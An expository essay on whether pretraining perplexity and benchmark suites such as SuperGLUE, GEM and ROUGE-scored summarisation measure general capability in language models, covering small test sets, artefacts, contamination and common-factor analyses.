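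Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 base models scored on the same held-out set from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier pace and about five months at the new one.

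Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence among others. A common objection is that base-model perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI itself notes that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, though reasoning clearly helps models solve problems.

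Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose over time, 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other pretraining data. If the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

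A model's loss before finetuning also doesn't fully predict its performance afterward, most clearly among models whose losses are close together. The OLMo-1B checkpoint that performed best as a base model was not the best after instruction tuning, and Yang and Park's models had nearly the same loss but performed very differently after finetuning. How well loss predicts finetuned performance also depends on the training recipe. In the first UL2 comparison, the T5-like model was by far the worst at predicting ordinary text but beat the GPT-like model by almost ten points on finetuned SuperGLUE.

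Perplexity looks more reliable when differences are large. Feng and colleagues, and Kotha and Liang, chose to measure loss because earlier studies had found that it tracks performance on tasks. OpenAI's move from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop of 23%, much larger than the 5% band in which Yang and Park found loss uninformative. But a limit on perplexity would separate models just above a threshold from models just below it, and at such small differences loss has been least reliable as a predictor of what a model can do after further training.

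## What SuperGLUE and GEM show about general capability

Researchers comparing pretraining recipes often use finetuned SuperGLUE scores as a proxy for language understanding and scores on a few GEM datasets as a proxy for text generation. The two suites were designed with nearly opposite ideas about how to summarise a model's performance.

### What the designers intended

Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE to replace GLUE, a benchmark that combined nine language tasks into one score. Little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people without special training, and the benchmark was no longer useful. They wanted SuperGLUE to again provide a simple, hard-to-game measure of progress towards general-purpose understanding of English.

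Other researchers proposed about 30 tasks for SuperGLUE, and the candidates left after screening were tested on both BERT and human annotators. Tasks were rejected if people found them too hard without long training or if BERT already did well on them. Tasks that require specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes, were also excluded. SuperGLUE therefore covers tasks on which BERT was behind ordinary readers in 2019. That makes it a good gauge of improvement over BERT, but the tasks are not a representative sample of what people do with language.

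Gehrmann and colleagues did not want GEM to produce a single score. They warned that a leaderboard encourages developers to optimise one number, and that no single metric can describe the quality of generated text. They criticised earlier suites that scored generation with one metric. They planned GEM as a "living benchmark" that would replace solved tasks and outdated metrics.

*GEMv2* (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) put more of this into practice and expanded the suite to 40 datasets in 51 languages, though 28 of the datasets include English and the next most common language, French, appears in only eight. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that trying to beat the best earlier score keeps outdated evaluation methods in use, and point out that papers often copy earlier scores that may come from different settings. GEMv2 therefore collects model outputs so that researchers can rescore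 them when a better metric appears.

Tay and colleagues used GEM in a much narrower way. They chose three English datasets, used ROUGE-L as the only metric, and combined the results with the SuperGLUE scores into one overall gain. GEM's designers let developers choose their own tasks and metrics, but they meant GEM to replace this kind of evaluation. Tay and colleagues added human evaluation of some generated text for the 20-billion-parameter model, but not for their comparison of pretraining objectives.

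### What a high finetuned SuperGLUE score means

SuperGLUE accepts any method and allows different weights for each of its eight tasks, so a finetuned score is usually the average of eight models, each finetuned on one task from the same pretrained weights. A high score shows that pretraining prepared the model well for learning these tasks from 250 to 101,000 labelled examples per task, but not that any one set of weights can do all eight. ST-MoE, for example, scored close to guessing from a bare prompt.

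Some developers have read much more into these scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* reports that in January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The human average of 89.8 on SuperGLUE is an odd target because low human scores on MultiRC and WiC account for about two thirds of its distance from 100. Suppose a model scores 5 points below people on each of CB, COPA and WSC, 10 points above them on each of MultiRC and WiC, and the same as them on the other three tasks. Its average would be 0.6 points above the human average, although it would make mistakes about pronouns and simple causes that people don't make.

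A model can also beat people on a task without understanding the text better. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain that some questions have more than one defensible answer, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. A person answers according to their own judgement, while a finetuned model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give. They cite a finding that 20% of the examples in several datasets of this kind are significantly ambiguous. This should affect CB less, since Wang and colleagues kept only examples on which more than 80% of annotators agreed.

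#### Small test sets

CB has 250 test questions, and finetuned BERT answered 83.6% of them correctly. The usual 95% confidence interval for an accuracy p on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.836 ± 1.96 × √(0.836 × 0.164/250) = 0.836 ± 0.046

BERT's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 79% to 88%. On CB's development set, which has fewer than 60 questions, the margin of error is almost 10 points either way. COPA's development set has 100 questions, so GPT-3's three-point zero-shot lead over UL2 is a difference of three questions. The interval for GPT-3's score of 91 runs from about 85 to 97.

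Weighting every task equally makes the problem worse. WSC has 146 test questions and BoolQ has 3,245, so one WSC answer moves the overall score 22 times as much as one BoolQ answer. For a model that gets about 90% on every task, sampling error gives the overall test score a standard error of roughly 0.5 points. About four fifths of the variance comes from WSC, CB and RTE, which have 696 questions between them. ST-MoE's test average of 91.2 is 1.4 points above the human estimate, or nearly three standard errors, but the human estimate has sampling error too.

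Bowman and Dahl calculate that a test needs a few thousand questions to reliably detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. Of SuperGLUE's tasks, only BoolQ and ReCoRD are that large. Better models need larger tests. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. They considered all eight SuperGLUE tasks effectively saturated by 2021, two years after the suite came out. The suite can still separate a weak finetuned model from a strong one, such as UL2's small causal decoder and encoder-decoder, which score 62 and 73, but it can't reliably rank models that score in the low nineties.

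#### Artefacts

An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model find the right label without doing the task. GLUE's version of the Winograd pronoun task had one that could instead mislead models, because many training sentences reappeared in the development set with the opposite label. A model that memorised the training set could therefore do far worse than chance. Wang and colleagues made sure that no sentence appeared in both sets of SuperGLUE's version.

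Other artefacts come from the way people write examples. Bowman and Dahl say that crowdworkers tend to produce repetitive, easy cases, and that systems at the top of leaderboards can fail simple tests of the same skills. One such test is HANS, which Mosbach and colleagues used to check for reliance on word overlap. SuperGLUE also has a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that test particular features of language, such as double negation. On this set, BERT's answers had a correlation of 23 with the right answers and people's had 77, where 100 is perfect. That gap is much larger than the 21 points between their overall scores, which don't include the diagnostic.

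One response is to collect only examples that fool a current model. Bowman and Dahl object that this guarantees low scores but not a better test. The test can leave out skills that the reference model already has, and a new model can score well by making different mistakes from the reference model rather than fewer mistakes.

#### Test questions in the training data

A model's training data may also contain test examples. C4, the web text used to train UL2, is a likely source of them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4 for benchmark examples copied exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation, and separated copies that include the label from copies of the question alone. Labelled copies make the test invalid, and unlabelled ones may still cause problems. The search found no labelled copies that came from people hosting datasets on the web.

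*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora, including C4, and found that several contain material from the Winograd Schema Challenge and parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE. The risk of contamination is probably greater for development scores than for test scores. SuperGLUE's WSC training and development examples come largely from the public Winograd data, while its test examples come from fiction books and have private labels. Prompted comparisons such as the one between UL2 and GPT-3 mostly use development data.

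Instruction tuning creates a more direct overlap. Wei and colleagues avoided it by leaving each type of task they tested out of the tuning data. But a model tuned on their full collection, which includes BoolQ, has learned from BoolQ's labels, so its "zero-shot" score on BoolQ is the score of a finetuned model that gets no examples in its prompt. This overlap matters much less for finetuned scores, because the developer trains on those labels anyway.

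### What ROUGE misses

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from XSum. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, has won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A finetuned GPT model summarised it as Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. The summary is fluent, but the surname and the nominating party are wrong.

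Its ROUGE-L score is 36.4. ROUGE counts 17 tokens in the summary and 16 in the reference, and the longest sequence they share is "Zac", "the", "2016", "London", "mayoral", "election", so

ROUGE-L = 2 × 6 / (17 + 16) = 0.364

The best system Maynez and colleagues tested averaged 31.3 over 500 articles, and UL2's small encoder-decoder averaged 31.9 on XSum after finetuning. A summary that gets the candidate's name and party wrong can therefore score higher than a good system does on average.

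Errors like this are common. Annotators found that more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained something the article didn't support. Most of these additions brought in outside information, and over 90% of those were false. The human-written references also have unsupported details, such as the year 2016, which the article about Goldsmith never mentions. As *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out, a model that sticks to the article can lose ROUGE points for omitting such details, though GEM's filtering of XSum reduces this problem.

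ROUGE is still somewhat useful. Another system's summary accurately said that Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election, and it scored 51.9. Maynez and colleagues also found that the pretrained model with the best ROUGE scores produced the most faithful and factual summaries. Their results suggest that ROUGE can separate systems that differ a lot, though it tracked faithfulness less well than an automatic check of whether the article implies the summary.

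Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, surveyed two decades of research on evaluating generated text and called the idea of a single reliable number a myth. In one study they cite, people rated summaries for relevance, faithfulness and two kinds of linguistic quality, and ROUGE did not significantly correlate with any of these ratings. In another, language quality and coverage of the source hardly correlated with each other, so one number could not have represented both. Still, every paper that introduced a summarisation model at the main language-processing conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used no other measure.

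They also report that different metrics rank systems of similar quality differently. UL2's five small encoder-decoders are within one point of each other on finetuned XSum and within 0.6 on finetuned ToTTo, so another metric might well have changed their order. The same researchers note that different implementations of ROUGE can change a score by more than half a point. That shouldn't affect comparisons inside the UL2 paper, but it does affect comparisons with scores copied from other papers.

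Human evaluation is the obvious alternative, but it is expensive. Under one careful protocol, checking the accuracy of a 300-word text takes an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and costs about $30. The typical study also has people rate only about 100 texts, too few to detect small differences between models.

### Why scores near the floor say little

Among the small models, the UL2 encoder-decoder had the best one-shot score on XSum, 11.5 ROUGE-L. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018), which introduced XSum, reported a score of 11.95 for a program that copies the article's first sentence. The two test sets differ slightly because GEM filtered XSum, but a score at this level is no evidence that a model can summarise.

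XSum's reference summaries average about 23 words. If a model's summary is the same length, multiplying its ROUGE-L score (as a fraction) by 23 gives the number of words in the sequence the two share. UL2's 11.5 corresponds to 2.7 shared words per summary and the T5-like model's 7.5 to 1.7. The 54% gain is therefore about one extra matching word, which might be a word as common as "the". The GPT-like model's score corresponds to less than a third of a word, which suggests that it usually wrote something other than a summary.

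The 20-billion-parameter UL2, by contrast, scored 19.8 in the one-shot setting. This is well above the score for copying the first sentence, though below the 22.7 that Narayan and colleagues got by using the reference summary to pick the best single sentence in each article. At that level, differences between models' scores are more likely to reflect how well they summarise.

On one-shot SuperGLUE, where the small models do worse than constant guessing, a change in how a model guesses can look like a change in ability. Switching from always answering "no" on BoolQ to always answering "yes" raises the average by about 3 points, though neither requires reading the passage. The ten small models in UL2's main comparison range only from 38.2 to 42.5.

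### The argument that no suite measures general capability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. The rooms have arbitrary themes, such as carrots or things on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that suites such as GLUE have the same flaw, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose it for particular reasons.

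One of the argument's two parts is about how researchers choose the tasks. A suite that measures general language understanding would need tasks derived from a theory of what understanding requires. GLUE's designers instead surveyed colleagues informally, then filtered the tasks by practical concerns such as licences and file formats. The resulting suite has little on how context changes meaning and doesn't properly cover negation. SuperGLUE's designers chose its tasks in a similar way.

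The general capability these benchmarks try to measure may also have no boundary. Knowledge of a language's grammar is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to another, but knowledge of the world is open-ended. SuperGLUE tests both together, so a good score can't show that a model has enough world knowledge for texts outside the suite. A text-only test also can't fully check whether a model connects words with physical and social situations. The paper argues that adding tasks would not fix this. It recommends benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, with audits, error analysis and systematically constructed test cases for broader questions.

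Bowman and Dahl agree with much of the diagnosis but think researchers can repair benchmarks. They accept that nobody can prove a dataset faithfully measures an abstract skill. They consider a benchmark valid if a clear improvement on it should also appear on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. They also want reliable labels, enough questions, and scores that don't reward harmful social biases, and they believe no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four criteria. Their proposal concerns specific tasks and leaves open whether an average over tasks can measure anything general.

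They also set few-shot learning aside, because limiting training data doesn't fit their goal of the best possible performance on a task. A benchmark that met their criteria would therefore still provide little evidence of how a model does from a prompt.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

Models' ranks on different benchmarks agree quite well, which we wouldn't expect if benchmark suites were arbitrary collections of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

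Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the source of this agreement. The method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks with the largest weights, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that scores high on this component tends to do better on all the benchmarks.

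*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same method to 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025, and also found strong positive correlations. It compares them with the *g* factor in psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. By that definition, a model could do many things and still have no general factor.

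#### How much of the common factor is time

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide span of years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of a trend shared by all benchmarks, with variance T, and an unrelated part, with variance W. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then

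r = T / (T + W)

If models span several years and T is four times W, the correlation is 0.8. Among models released within a few months of each other, T might be only half of W, which would lower the correlation to 0.33. A correlation of 0.68 requires T to be only about twice W. The calculation assumes only that developers improved their models' scores on all the benchmarks over the same period, not that a single ability drives the scores.

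Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

A small piece of evidence favours the contingent explanation. The next component, which was only borderline significant, gave high scores to models that did well on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. That fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding and suggests that this investment didn't carry over fully to mathematics. A better test would be whether scores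 on an unusual task that models haven't trained on follow the common factor, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

#### Whether the common factor extends across regimes

Epoch AI's benchmarks test models by prompting, and the common factor may not extend to finetuned performance. Among the five larger models that Tay and colleagues compare, the rank correlation between finetuned and zero-shot SuperGLUE scores is −0.3, even though both use the same eight tasks. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a model with a high finetuned score need not have a high prompted one.

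UL2's ten small models show a similar pattern. Across them, the rank correlation between finetuned SuperGLUE and finetuned XSum scores is 0.87, although the tasks are very different. This is largely because the encoder-decoders did better than the decoders on both. The rank correlation between finetuned and one-shot SuperGLUE scores is −0.21, which is not surprising if the one-shot scores mostly reflect how the models guess.

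The common factor and the museum argument are therefore compatible. A model's score on one set of prompted benchmarks helps predict its scores on others, especially when the models differ greatly. This is a good reason not to call benchmarks arbitrary. But the correlation isn't evidence about abilities that no benchmark tests, and it is little help in choosing between models of about the same age and quality. It also doesn't justify using finetuned SuperGLUE scores as a measure of general capability, because finetuning measures how well a model learns a task from labels, which prompted benchmarks don't test.

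### Work on validity since 2025

Researchers have recently begun to study benchmarks with methods from educational and psychological testing. Their main concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. It concludes that claims are poorly supported when tasks are only weakly linked to the abilities they are supposed to measure, and it offers a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

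In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They used factor analysis, which tests whether a few hidden abilities can explain many scores, and generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among its sources. They report that aggregate scores contain substantial measurement noise, so a difference in rank may not reflect a difference in capability. Researchers also disagree on the number of hidden abilities. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three in language-model scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

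The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until 2025, listed base models alongside finetuned versions. It tested them all by prompting, so it showed how finetuning changed prompted performance but not how well a base model would learn a new task. Researchers who need to measure both usually put together their own tests, and the T5Gemma team still used SuperGLUE to measure finetuned performance.
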